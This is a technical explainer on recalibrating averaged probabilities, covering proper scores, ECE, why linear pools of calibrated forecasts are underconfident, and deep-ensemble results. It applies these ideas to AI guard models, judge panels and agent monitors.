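# Recalibrating averaged probabilities: from forecast combination to AI safety classifiers and evaluators

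## Calibration, pooling and where AI scores are averaged

When several sources each give a probability for the same event, the simplest way to combine the probabilities is to average them. Forecasters have done this for decades, and companies that run AI systems now do it with the outputs of classifiers and language models. For example, a chatbot service might run three classifiers on every request, each estimating the probability that the user is attempting misuse, such as getting help with malware. If they output 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for one request, the system reports the average, 0.7, and someone on the safety team has to decide how to interpret it.

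Averaging doesn't guarantee that about seven in ten requests with a score of 0.7 are misuse, as the score suggests. To find out, the team has to collect past requests with known labels and count what share of those with an average of 0.7 were misuse. If 85% were, the team can replace 0.7 with 0.85 from then on, which is called recalibration.

### Calibration and sharpness

A classifier's score is calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the cases scored p are positive, meaning they are what the classifier looks for (here, misuse). In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p, where S is the score and Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise. If ten requests score 0.7 and seven of them are misuse, the score is calibrated on those ten. Calibration can't be judged from a single request. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a case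 scored 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is positive and by 0.7 if it is negative. Calibration therefore depends on the set of cases as well as the score, and a score that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on another.

An invented example illustrates the other definitions. The team labels 1,000 past requests and finds 200 cases of misuse, so the base rate, the share of positive cases regardless of score, is 0.2. In this example, the averaged score takes only three values, which keeps the arithmetic short.

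| Averaged score | Requests | Misuse | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 35 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |

None of the three values matches its observed share, so the score is not calibrated. Its sharpness, the average distance of the probabilities from the base rate, is 0.14 (700 requests at a distance of 0.1, 200 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.5). Sharpness matters because a classifier can be calibrated and still be useless for finding misuse. One that outputs 0.2 for every request is perfectly calibrated on this set but has a sharpness of zero. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the goal as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. The team can compute sharpness, as defined here, from only the scores and the base rate, but to check calibration it must also know how many requests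 at each score were misuse.

A reliability diagram plots the table, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. A calibrated score puts every point on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than the score implied. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce an early set of such figures, for 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so that point sits slightly above the diagonal. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so analysts usually sort them into bins and plot one point per bin. Because the choice of bins can change the diagram, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, fit a curve that never falls instead of binning by hand.

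In the invented example, the point for 0.1 lies below the diagonal and the points for 0.3 and 0.7 lie above it. This steep shape means the score is underconfident, with values too close to the base rate. An overconfident score gives a flatter shape. For example, requests scored 0.7 might be misuse only half the time, and requests scored 0.1 might be misuse 15% of the time.

### Scoring the probabilities

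The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A request given a probability of 0.7 has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is misuse and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is harmless. The average over the 1,000 requests in the example is 0.100. Some papers still use Brier's original version, which sums over both classes and is therefore twice as large for yes/no questions.

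Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. The same request has a log loss of 0.36 if it is misuse and 1.20 if it is harmless. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a harmless request is scored 0.99, it gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, and if it is scored exactly 1, the log loss is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had an infinite average log loss but a finite Brier score.

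Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the true probability. Suppose 85% of a group of requests are misuse. Reporting 0.7 for all of them gives an average Brier loss of 0.150. Reporting 0.85 gives 0.1275, the lowest average possible when every request gets the same number.

Most papers on AI classifiers report expected calibration error (ECE). It uses confidence, the probability given to the more likely verdict, so a misuse probability of 0.3 counts as a verdict of "harmless" with confidence 0.7. The analyst sorts cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the example, the 700 requests at 0.1 have confidence 0.9, and the verdict is right for 95% of them, a gap of 0.05. The requests at 0.3 and 0.7 all have confidence 0.7,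 so they fall in the same bin, where the verdict is right for 205 out of 300, or 68%. That gap is under 0.02, and the ECE is 0.04.

The verdict is right for 60% of the requests at 0.3 and for 85% of those at 0.7, and the two errors nearly cancel because both groups fall in the same bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors in this way. Binning by misuse probability, a variant that Silva Filho and colleagues call binary-ECE, separates the two groups and gives 0.07. Silva Filho and colleagues also note that a classifier can bring its ECE to zero by always outputting the base rate. Doing so here would raise the Brier score from 0.100 to 0.160, which is a good reason to report a proper score next to any ECE.

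### The linear pool and the recalibration map

The members of an average are the models or forecasters whose scores go into it. A linear pool is a weighted average of their probabilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Equal weights on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.7, while weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.675. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. "Pooled score" means the output of a linear pool unless another rule is named.

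A pooled score of 0.7 can come from members that all give 0.7, from scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, or from scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The pooled score doesn't show how far the members disagreed, and requests with the same pooled score can differ considerably.

A recalibration map is a function, fitted on labelled cases, that turns a score into a calibrated probability. For the example it is just the table read across: 0.1 becomes 0.05, 0.3 becomes 0.40 and 0.7 becomes 0.85. Applying it lowers the average Brier score from 0.100 to 0.094 and the log loss from 0.338 to 0.316, and it raises sharpness from 0.14 to 0.21. (Those gains are on the same requests that produced the map. New requests would probably show somewhat less.)

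All three values moved further from the base rate of 0.2. Extremizing a pooled probability means moving it away from the base rate, and anti-extremizing means moving it closer. Some authors measure from 0.5 instead, so a correction from 0.3 to 0.4 would count as anti-extremizing under their convention, but as extremizing relative to a base rate of 0.2.

### What AI systems average

Three kinds of AI system produce scores that people pool. One is the guard model, a classifier (usually itself a language model) that screens what users send to a chatbot and what it sends back. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call these two jobs prompt classification and response classification. Some guards score a response while it is still being written. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that updates its risk score with every token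 (a word or part of a word) and flags the response once the score crosses a threshold.

Panels of language-model judges grade other models' answers because human grading is slow and expensive. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a panel of nine judges from seven model families. AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. A monitor takes the transcript of an agent's session as input and outputs a suspicion score. A developer may average several monitors' scores for the same transcript, which is what pooling means here. Averaging one monitor's scores over the steps of a session is a different operation, because each step is a separate event and a single bad step may be what matters.

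The numbers that go into these averages are of four sorts, and only some of them are probabilities to begin with.

A guard's token probabilities come from its logits, the raw numbers it computes for every possible next token before choosing a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two labels, a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", and compute e^a / (e^a + e^b). If a exceeds b by 0.85, the result is 0.70. This number has the form of a probability, but only labelled cases can show whether it is calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a content moderation benchmark, leaves the column for token probabilities blank for one OpenAI reasoning model because the company's interface does not provide them.

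Stated confidences are what a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Hu asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescales it. Stated confidences are easy to average wrongly because each one refers to the judge's own verdict. If one judge answers "misuse" with confidence 0.7 and another answers "harmless" with confidence 0.7, the average confidence is 0.7, but the average probability of misuse is 0.5.

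Averaging yes/no votes produces a score, which with three voters can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The voters can be different models, as in Kohli's panel, or the same model asked repeatedly. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, put each question to a model ten times and use the winning answer's share as its confidence. If seven of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7, though this measures how consistently the model answers.

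Severity grades measure how bad or good something is. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models graded the output of ten others on 300 patient records, covering diagnosis, clinical reasoning and patient safety, and the researchers averaged the three grades. A mean grade of 3.5 is not a probability until someone fits a map from grades to outcomes or, as in that study, to human experts' scores. Commercial moderation services pose a milder form of this problem. Liu and colleagues excluded these services from their tests because the scores cannot simply be interpreted as probabilities.

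### When the number matters

A team that weighs expected harm needs the probability itself to be accurate. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule: act when the probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If wrongly blocking a request is four times as harmful as letting a mild abuse through, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A pooled score of 0.7 is below the threshold, so the request goes through. But if 85% of requests with that score are misuse, as in the example, the team should have blocked it.

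Escalation to human reviewers often works the same way. Tian and colleagues describe pipelines that automatically accept a judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to people. Accepting every verdict at confidence 0.9 implies tolerating one error in ten, but the actual error rate will differ if the confidence is miscalibrated.

Adding up calibrated scores also estimates how common violations are. The pooled scores in the example add up to 200, the correct total, but only because the errors cancel over the whole set. The 100 requests scored at 0.7 add up to 70 predicted cases of misuse, but there were 85. An analyst who looked only at the high-scoring requests would therefore underestimate the amount of misuse among them.

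The score can also be combined with other evidence, such as the history of the account behind a request. Suppose that history is three times as common among misusers as among everyone else, and is independent of the score once the true label is fixed. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of misuse by three. A probability of 0.7 rises to 0.875 and one of 0.85 rises to 0.944, so the remaining probability that the request is not misuse is more than twice as large in the first case.

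Other uses need only the ranking, so the pooled score doesn't have to be recalibrated. If reviewers can read 100 transcripts a day and always take the most suspicious ones, applying any strictly increasing map to the scores leaves them with the same 100. Such a map also leaves the ROC curve unchanged, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes a guard model's ranking from its threshold, which can be badly placed even when the model ranks examples well.

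### Three questions about a pooled score

An average of probabilities may need recalibration even when the probabilities being averaged are calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated probabilities is never calibrated. AI classifiers are seldom calibrated to begin with, so their averages can be off because of the classifiers' own miscalibration as well as the averaging.

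Evidence that a pooled score is miscalibrated is not enough to show that it should be extremized. Extremizing was the right correction in the invented example, but if three classifiers all output 0.95 for requests of which 80% are misuse, their average is also 0.95, and the map has to lower it to 0.8. Other scores need a map that doesn't consistently move them toward or away from 0.5, for instance when every value is 0.1 too high.

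A fitted map can become outdated, because it records how often cases with a given score were positive in one labelled sample, while users, attackers and the models themselves all change. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, apart from changes in base rates or costs. Hu's benchmark contains about as many harmful items as benign ones, but few real services receive such a mix. The medical panel had 300 expert scores to calibrate against and more than 10,000 gradings to do, so its map has to hold for many answers that no expert checked.

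## Why an average of calibrated probabilities is underconfident

Even if the safety team recalibrates each of its three classifiers separately, the average of the three will need further correction, because it will on the whole be too close to the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this in a theorem that first appeared in a 2008 technical report.

A medical example from Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the intuition. A patient has an MRI scan and a blood test, and two calibrated doctors each look at one of the results. Neither finds anything wrong, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Anyone who saw both results would be more confident than that, but the average of 0.9 and 0.9 is still 0.9. (This takes for granted that fewer than 90% of such patients are healthy, so that each clean result is good news.)

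The theorem applies to far more than independent forecasters like the doctors in this example, who have separate evidence.

### What the theorem assumes

The argument assumes that every member of the pool is calibrated and that at least two members with positive weight sometimes give different scores. Calibration means that E[Y | pᵢ] = pᵢ, where pᵢ is the score of member i and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The second assumption, that P(pᵢ ≠ pⱼ) > 0 for some pair of members with positive weight, fails only if all such members give identical scores on every case.

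The theorem doesn't assume that the members are independent or exchangeable. It applies to three classifiers trained on almost the same data if each is calibrated and they sometimes disagree. Independence does affect how far a particular pooled score should move, and some formulas for that adjustment require it.

Two conditions are easier to overlook. First, all the members must be calibrated on the same set of cases. If the team calibrated one classifier on English requests and another on Spanish ones, both may be miscalibrated on the service's traffic as a whole. Second, the weights must be fixed before the scores come in, which excludes the median and the trimmed mean. A broader result by Satopää doesn't need fixed weights. It covers any rule, such as the geometric mean, whose output lies strictly between the lowest and highest predictions whenever they differ. If the forecasters are calibrated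 and have finite information, no such rule can use everything their predictions reveal.

### The proof

Take all the cases that one member scores 0.7. Since 70% of them are positive, the average of Y × pᵢ over these cases is 0.7 × 0.7, which is pᵢ². The same holds at every other score, so over all cases

E[Y pᵢ] = E[pᵢ²].

The pooled score is p = Σ wᵢpᵢ. Multiplying the equation for each member by its weight and adding them up gives

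E[Y p] = Σ wᵢ E[pᵢ²].

On any single case, the weighted average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the weighted variance of the scores. For scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with equal weights, the average square is 0.4967 and the squared average is 0.49, a difference of 0.0067. The disagreement term, D, is the expected value of this variance over all cases, so

E[Y p] = E[p²] + D.

If the pooled score were calibrated, the first step would apply to it too, so E[Y p] would equal E[p²]. That requires D = 0. But D is positive whenever two members with positive weight sometimes differ, so in that case the pooled score can't be calibrated.

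### How large the effect is

The same equation gives the size and direction of the error. Calibrated members all have the base rate as their average score, and so does the pool. Subtracting the squared base rate from both sides turns the equation into one about covariance, Cov(Y, p) = Var(p) + D. Dividing by Var(p) gives the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the outcome from the pooled score:

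slope = 1 + D / Var(p).

On a reliability diagram, a calibrated score has a slope of 1. Here the slope is always greater than 1, which means the score is underconfident. The line passes through the point where the score and the observed share both equal the base rate, so the base rate is the natural pivot for a correction.

By the theorem, the pool also lacks sharpness, meaning that a calibrated version of it would have a larger variance. This also follows from the slope. The covariance between the calibrated version and the pool can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the calibrated version's standard deviation is at least the slope times the pool's.

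Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two members each score every case either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations of scores are equally common.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
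| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Members A and B are both calibrated. When A gives 0.25, the share of positives is 0 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, or 0.25 overall. The same calculation works for A's 0.75 and for B. But when the average of their probabilities is 0.25, no case is positive, and when it is 0.75, every case is.

The members disagree on half the cases, where each is 0.25 away from the average. The variance between members is 0.0625 on those cases and zero on the rest, so D is 0.03125. On the other half, the average is 0.25 away from the base rate of 0.5, so Var(p) is also 0.03125. The slope is therefore 2, and doubling each average's distance from 0.5 gives exactly the values in the last column.

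Suppose the members agree on 90% of cases instead of half, with those cases split evenly between the two scores, and both stay calibrated. D falls to 0.00625 and Var(p) rises to 0.05625, so the slope is 1.11. If half of the cases they disagree on are still positive, an average of 0.25 should be corrected to 0.22 and an average of 0.75 to 0.78. The theorem still holds, but the correction is so small that a team might reasonably ignore it.

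In Satopää's analysis, the arithmetic mean is underconfident because it gives too little weight to evidence that only one forecaster has. It gives shared evidence its proper weight, so Satopää considers it inaccurate to explain the underconfidence by saying that averaging counts shared evidence several times. The analysis fits the slope formula, since forecasters who know mostly the same things have a small D.

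### Underconfident overall, but not at every score

A slope above 1 describes the pool as a whole, but individual values can need the opposite correction. In this invented example, one classifier receives only the text of a request, and the other also receives the account's history. The four rows are equally common, and both classifiers are calibrated.

| Text only | Text and history | Average | Share misuse |
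|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

D is 0.01 and Var(p) is 0.10, so the slope is 1.1 and the average is underconfident, as the theorem predicts. But a pooled score of 0.7 should be recalibrated to 0.6, which is closer to the base rate of 0.5. The account history lowered the second classifier's score from 0.8 to 0.6, and averaging undid half of that adjustment. A team that relied on the theorem to extremize every pooled score would make the middle two rows worse. The proof shows that the scores need a map that makes them more extreme overall, but finding the map's shape requires labelled cases.

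### Two forecasters with separate evidence

Ranjan and Gneiting illustrated their theorem by simulating two forecasters. Their follow-up, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011), gives the full model. Each case has two independent pieces of evidence, a₁ and a₂, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The event happens with probability Φ(a₁ + a₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability.

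The first forecaster sees only a₁ and averages over the possible values of a₂, which gives p₁ = Φ(a₁ / √(1 + σ₂²)). Dividing by the square root pulls the forecast toward 0.5, which is right because the forecaster is missing part of the evidence. The second forecaster sees only a₂ and averages over a₁ in the same way, and both are calibrated.

Someone who knows both forecasts can undo the two divisions. The best combination is

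Φ(√(1 + σ₂²) Φ⁻¹(p₁) + √(1 + σ₁²) Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Both multipliers are greater than 1, whereas the weights in an average sum to 1. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, two forecasts of 0.7 combine to 0.93, while the linear pool gives 0.7.

The slope in that case is 2, because the two scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. But a line with that slope would turn a pooled score of 0.8 into 1.1, which isn't a valid probability. Ranjan and Gneiting instead apply a curve from the beta distribution to the pooled score, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

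Fitted models are never exactly calibrated, but their average can show the same effect. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado trained two logistic regressions on simulated data, each using one of two features. Both were nearly calibrated, but their average was substantially less so. On real data, they averaged a logistic regression and a random forest that predicted credit risk, then fitted a recalibration map to the average on separate cases. On the test set, the map worsened the log loss from 0.52 to 0.75 and the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.18. They attributed this to estimating the map from a finite sample. The theorem guarantees that some map would improve a pool of calibrated members, but a team may not have enough labels to find it.

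### Grades and continuous quantities

The proof needs only E[Y | pᵢ] = pᵢ, which makes sense for any numerical outcome, not just when Y is 0 or 1. Satopää and Ungar (2015) state the theorem in this general form in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, so it also covers averaged severity grades.

The four-cell example also works for grades from 1 to 5. Suppose two judges give every answer either a 2 or a 4, and that, for each judge, experts' grades average 2 for the answers it grades 2 and 4 for the answers it grades 4. If the judges agree and disagree as in the table above, experts' grades average 1 for the answers both judges grade 2 and 5 for the answers both grade 4. This assumes that each judge is right on average at every grade it gives. Matching the experts' overall mean is not enough, because a judge can do that and still be too harsh on good answers and too lenient on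 bad ones.

Satopää and Ungar also ran a simulation whose results match the slope formula. The outcome had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and five calibrated forecasters made forecasts with variances of 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. When the forecasters had entirely separate evidence, their equally weighted average had a variance of 0.80 / 25 = 0.032. The average variance of the individual forecasts was 0.16, so D is 0.16 − 0.032 = 0.128 and the formula gives a slope of 5. When Satopää and Ungar fitted the weights and the slope to 10,000 simulated cases, they estimated nearly equal weights and a slope of 5.01. On new cases, extremizing by this amount reduced the mean squared error from 0.72 for the plain average to 0.20.

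They repeated the exercise with forecasters whose evidence overlapped heavily. The estimated slope was 1.30, and the formula gave 1.27 for the weights they fitted. Extremizing helped much less, lowering the error of the best weighted average from 0.79 to 0.78.

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, had already studied experts who give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as a temperature. Such an expert is calibrated if the true value falls below the stated 10% point 10% of the time, below the 20% point 20% of the time, and so on. Hora proved that averaging well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. (Averaging can improve it when the experts are overconfident, which Hora also showed.)

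Gneiting and Ranjan found a shorter proof that also gives the direction of the error. It uses the percentile at which the true value lands in each forecast distribution. A calibrated expert's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12. The percentile under the averaged distribution is the average of the experts' percentiles, and it has a smaller variance unless the experts always give the same distribution. True values therefore land near the middle of the averaged distribution too often, because that distribution is too wide.

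### Why a miscalibrated pool can still beat its members

The disagreement that makes the pool miscalibrated also makes its Brier score better than the members' average. With the earlier scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, if the request is misuse, the members' Brier scores average 0.0967 and the pool's is 0.09. If the request is harmless, the members' average is 0.4967 and the pool's score is 0.49. Either way, the pool is better by 0.0067, which is the variance of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves this for a large family of proper scores that includes the Brier score but not log loss. Over many cases, the average advantage is D, whether or not the members are calibrated.

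The miscalibration also appears as a gap between the Brier score that the pool's probabilities imply and its actual Brier score. A probability of p implies an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). In the four-cell example, each member's implied and actual scores are both 0.1875. The pool's implied score is higher, at 0.219, because averaging 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5, which is less confident than either. Its actual score is lower, at 0.156. These are D above and D below the members' score, respectively. Krüger proves that this gap of 2D appears whenever each member's average score matches what its probabilities imply, which is a weaker condition than calibration.

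This helps reconcile two pieces of advice about diversity. Wang and colleagues warn that seeking out diverse forecasts may harm a probabilistic forecast, because disagreement makes the pool less sharp. Krüger wants the members to be as diverse as possible for a given average performance. More disagreement both harms and helps an unadjusted pool, and recalibration removes the harm while keeping the benefit. In the four-cell example, recalibration lowers the pool's Brier score from 0.156 to 0.125. More generally, the best straight-line correction lowers the expected squared error by D² / Var(p). When the two members agree on 90% of cases, this reduction is less than 0.001.

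Averaging guarantees only that the pool beats the average member. In Satopää and Ungar's simulation with overlapping evidence, the best single forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.814 and the plain average had 0.825. Recalibration also can't restore information that averaging has discarded, because it receives only the average. The extremized average in that simulation reached 0.776, but the best possible combination of the five individual forecasts reached 0.684 by adding up four of them and subtracting three times the fifth, whose evidence all the others shared.

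## Averaging models that are overconfident

The theorem assumes that the averaged models are calibrated, but neural networks are often overconfident. Averaging makes their scores less extreme, so the average of several overconfident classifiers can be better calibrated than any of them. It can also remain overconfident or become underconfident. The result depends on how overconfident the classifiers are and how much they disagree, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) derives an identity that relates the two.

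### The deviation identity

Rahaman and Thiery subtract the Brier score that the probabilities imply, p(1 − p), from the actual Brier score and average over all cases:

deviation = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)].

A calibrated score has a deviation of zero. A positive deviation means the score is overconfident, because the actual errors are larger than the probabilities imply, and a negative deviation means it is underconfident.

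Because Y is 0 or 1, the expression in brackets equals (Y − p)(1 − 2p). Its average over cases where the model's verdict has confidence c and accuracy a is (2c − 1)(c − a). The deviation is therefore the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by 2c − 1, which is largest for confident verdicts and zero for scores of exactly 0.5. If a judge is always 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, its deviation is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135.

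To find the deviation of a pool, multiply out the product:

(Y − p)(1 − 2p) = Y − p − 2Yp + 2p².

The terms Y, −p and −2Yp don't involve p², so their value for the pool is just the weighted average of their values for the members. The exception is 2p², because the pool's expected square is smaller than the members' average by D, as in the proof of the theorem. Therefore

deviation of the pool = average deviation of the members − 2D.

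If the members are calibrated, the pool's deviation is −2D, the gap Krüger found between actual and implied Brier scores. If the members are overconfident, the pool stays overconfident as long as their average deviation is greater than 2D.

D depends only on the scores, so a team can estimate it from unlabelled requests. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) makes this point about its measure of disagreement, which equals 2D for yes/no questions. Estimating the members' deviations requires labels, so a team can't tell from disagreement alone whether a pool is overconfident.

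The identity also relates the deviation to the slope of the least-squares line in the reliability diagram. When the average score equals the base rate, that slope is 1 − deviation / (2 Var(p)), so a positive deviation means a slope below 1. When the average score differs from the base rate, the deviation can be misleading because it measures confidence from 0.5 rather than from the base rate. For example, if a guard model scores every request 0.3 but only 10% are misuse, the deviation is −0.08, which suggests underconfidence even though the scores are too far from the base rate.

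### How much disagreement cancels the overconfidence

Suppose half of all requests are misuse, and each judge on a panel gives every request either 0.95 or 0.05. Each judge is right on 80% of the misuse requests and 80% of the others, so each has the deviation of 0.135 calculated above.

Let r be the error correlation between any two judges. One of the two is right and the other wrong on a share 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − r) = 0.32(1 − r) of requests. On those requests their scores differ by 0.9, so the expected squared difference is 0.81 × 0.32(1 − r) = 0.2592(1 − r). For an equally weighted panel of k judges, this gives

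2D = 0.2592(1 − r)(k − 1)/k.

The table shows the pool's deviation when errors are independent and when their correlation is 0.5, along with the correlation at which the deviation is zero.

| Judges | Deviation at r = 0 | Deviation at r = 0.5 | Zero deviation at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.070 | r = −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.038 | 0.049 | r = 0.22 |
| 9 | −0.095 | 0.020 | r = 0.41 |
| Very many | −0.124 | 0.005 | r = 0.48 |

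With three judges, the pool is underconfident if the error correlation is below 0.22 and overconfident if it is above. Adding judges raises this threshold, but never beyond 0.48. If the judges' errors are more correlated than that, the panel is overconfident no matter how large it is. (The title of Kohli's paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, suggests how far a real panel can be from independence.)

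The threshold depends on how confident the judges are. If they gave 0.85 or 0.15 and were still right 80% of the time, a panel of three would be overconfident only above a correlation of 0.67. If they gave 0.99 or 0.01, the panel would be overconfident above a correlation of 0.09. So a team can't tell from the error correlation alone which way to correct a panel.

A pool can have a deviation of zero and still be miscalibrated, because errors at different scores can cancel. In the panel of three, for example, suppose the judges are either all right or all wrong together on a fraction r of requests and err independently on the rest. At the correlation where the deviation is zero, the results are as follows.

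| Verdicts | Share of requests | Pool's confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 62.5% | 0.95 | 92% |
| Two against one | 37.5% | 0.65 | 80% |

The unanimous verdicts contribute 0.625 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.017 to the deviation and the split verdicts 0.375 × 0.3 × (−0.15) = −0.017, so the two cancel. A recalibration map would have to lower 0.95 to 0.92 but raise 0.65 to 0.80. If r rises to 0.5, unanimous verdicts are right only 86% of the time, while split verdicts are still right 80% of the time. The panel is then overconfident overall, but moving every score closer to the base rate would make the split verdicts' probabilities even less accurate.

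### Experiments with neural networks

Most of the evidence on averaging overconfident models comes from deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task. They have long had a reputation for good calibration. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still calls them the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, but adds that their apparent advantage shrinks when the individual networks are properly calibrated.

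Rahaman and Thiery attributed that reputation to the overconfidence of the networks used in early studies. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using networks trained on all 50,000 training images. The individual networks had an average ECE of 9.8%, and averaging them reduced it to 5.9%. They then recalibrated each network with temperature scaling, which raises all the class probabilities to the same power and rescales them to sum to one. The networks' own ECE fell to 2.1%, but that of their average rose to 13.2% because it was now severely underconfident. The average was right on 78.4% of test images both before and after recalibration.

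Most of their other experiments used very small training sets and mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a network might be trained on an image that is 60% cat and 40% dog, with a label in the same proportions. Mixup tends to make networks underconfident, and averaging their predictions makes them more so. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, single networks had an average ECE of 7.3%, while the average of 30 networks had an ECE of 13.9%. With 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 5.4% to 17.8%. Accuracy and Brier score still improved in both experiments.

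In the CIFAR-10 results, the ECE also rose with ensemble size, from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. The increases over a single network are almost proportional to (k − 1)/k, the same factor as in the panel of judges. The match is only suggestive, since ECE, unlike the deviation, doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Wu and Gales (2021) found the contrast between types of network in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*. They trained four architectures on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images and averaged ten networks of each type.

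| Architecture | Accuracy of one network | ECE of one network | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 80% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76% | 11.7% | 2.5% |

LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, had the lowest calibration error before averaging, and averaging quadrupled it. The two DenseNets had the largest errors before averaging and the smallest after. Recalibrating the DenseNet-121 average barely changed its ECE, so overconfidence and disagreement evidently came close to cancelling out. When Wu and Gales calibrated the individual networks first, the average was underconfident for every architecture they plotted.

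They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the Brier score. Each network assigns its own preferred answer at least as much probability as any other answer, including the one the ensemble chooses. The ensemble's average confidence therefore can't exceed the networks' average confidence. If the networks' confidence matches their accuracy and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident.

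Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, repeated the comparison on images, graphs, tabular data and news articles, using ensembles of four or eight. On the news task, the networks had an average ECE of 3.8% and the ensemble had 2.1%. After they recalibrated each network separately, the networks improved to 1.6% but the ensemble worsened to 4.2%. The images showed the same reversal on a smaller scale, with the ensemble going from 0.9% to 1.3%. The other two tasks are less informative. The tabular networks were almost perfectly calibrated throughout, and on the graphs, where only about 160 cases were available for fitting, recalibration made the individual networks worse. (An earlier paper, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), also found one dataset on which scaling the networks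 before averaging gave much worse results than averaging alone.)

If averaging reduces confidence, the best members for an ensemble may be somewhat overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found support for this when they chose a single temperature to minimize an image ensemble's log loss. The ensemble's ECE fell to 0.5%, while its members' ECE rose from 1.2% to 1.7%. They also compared two stopping rules, one that stopped training each network when its own validation loss stopped improving and one that stopped them all when the ensemble's loss did. Using the ensemble's loss meant training for longer, which generally made the networks individually less calibrated but gave the ensemble lower error and log loss. Calibrating each member without regard to the ensemble is clearly not enough, though whether to recalibrate before or after averaging is a separate question.

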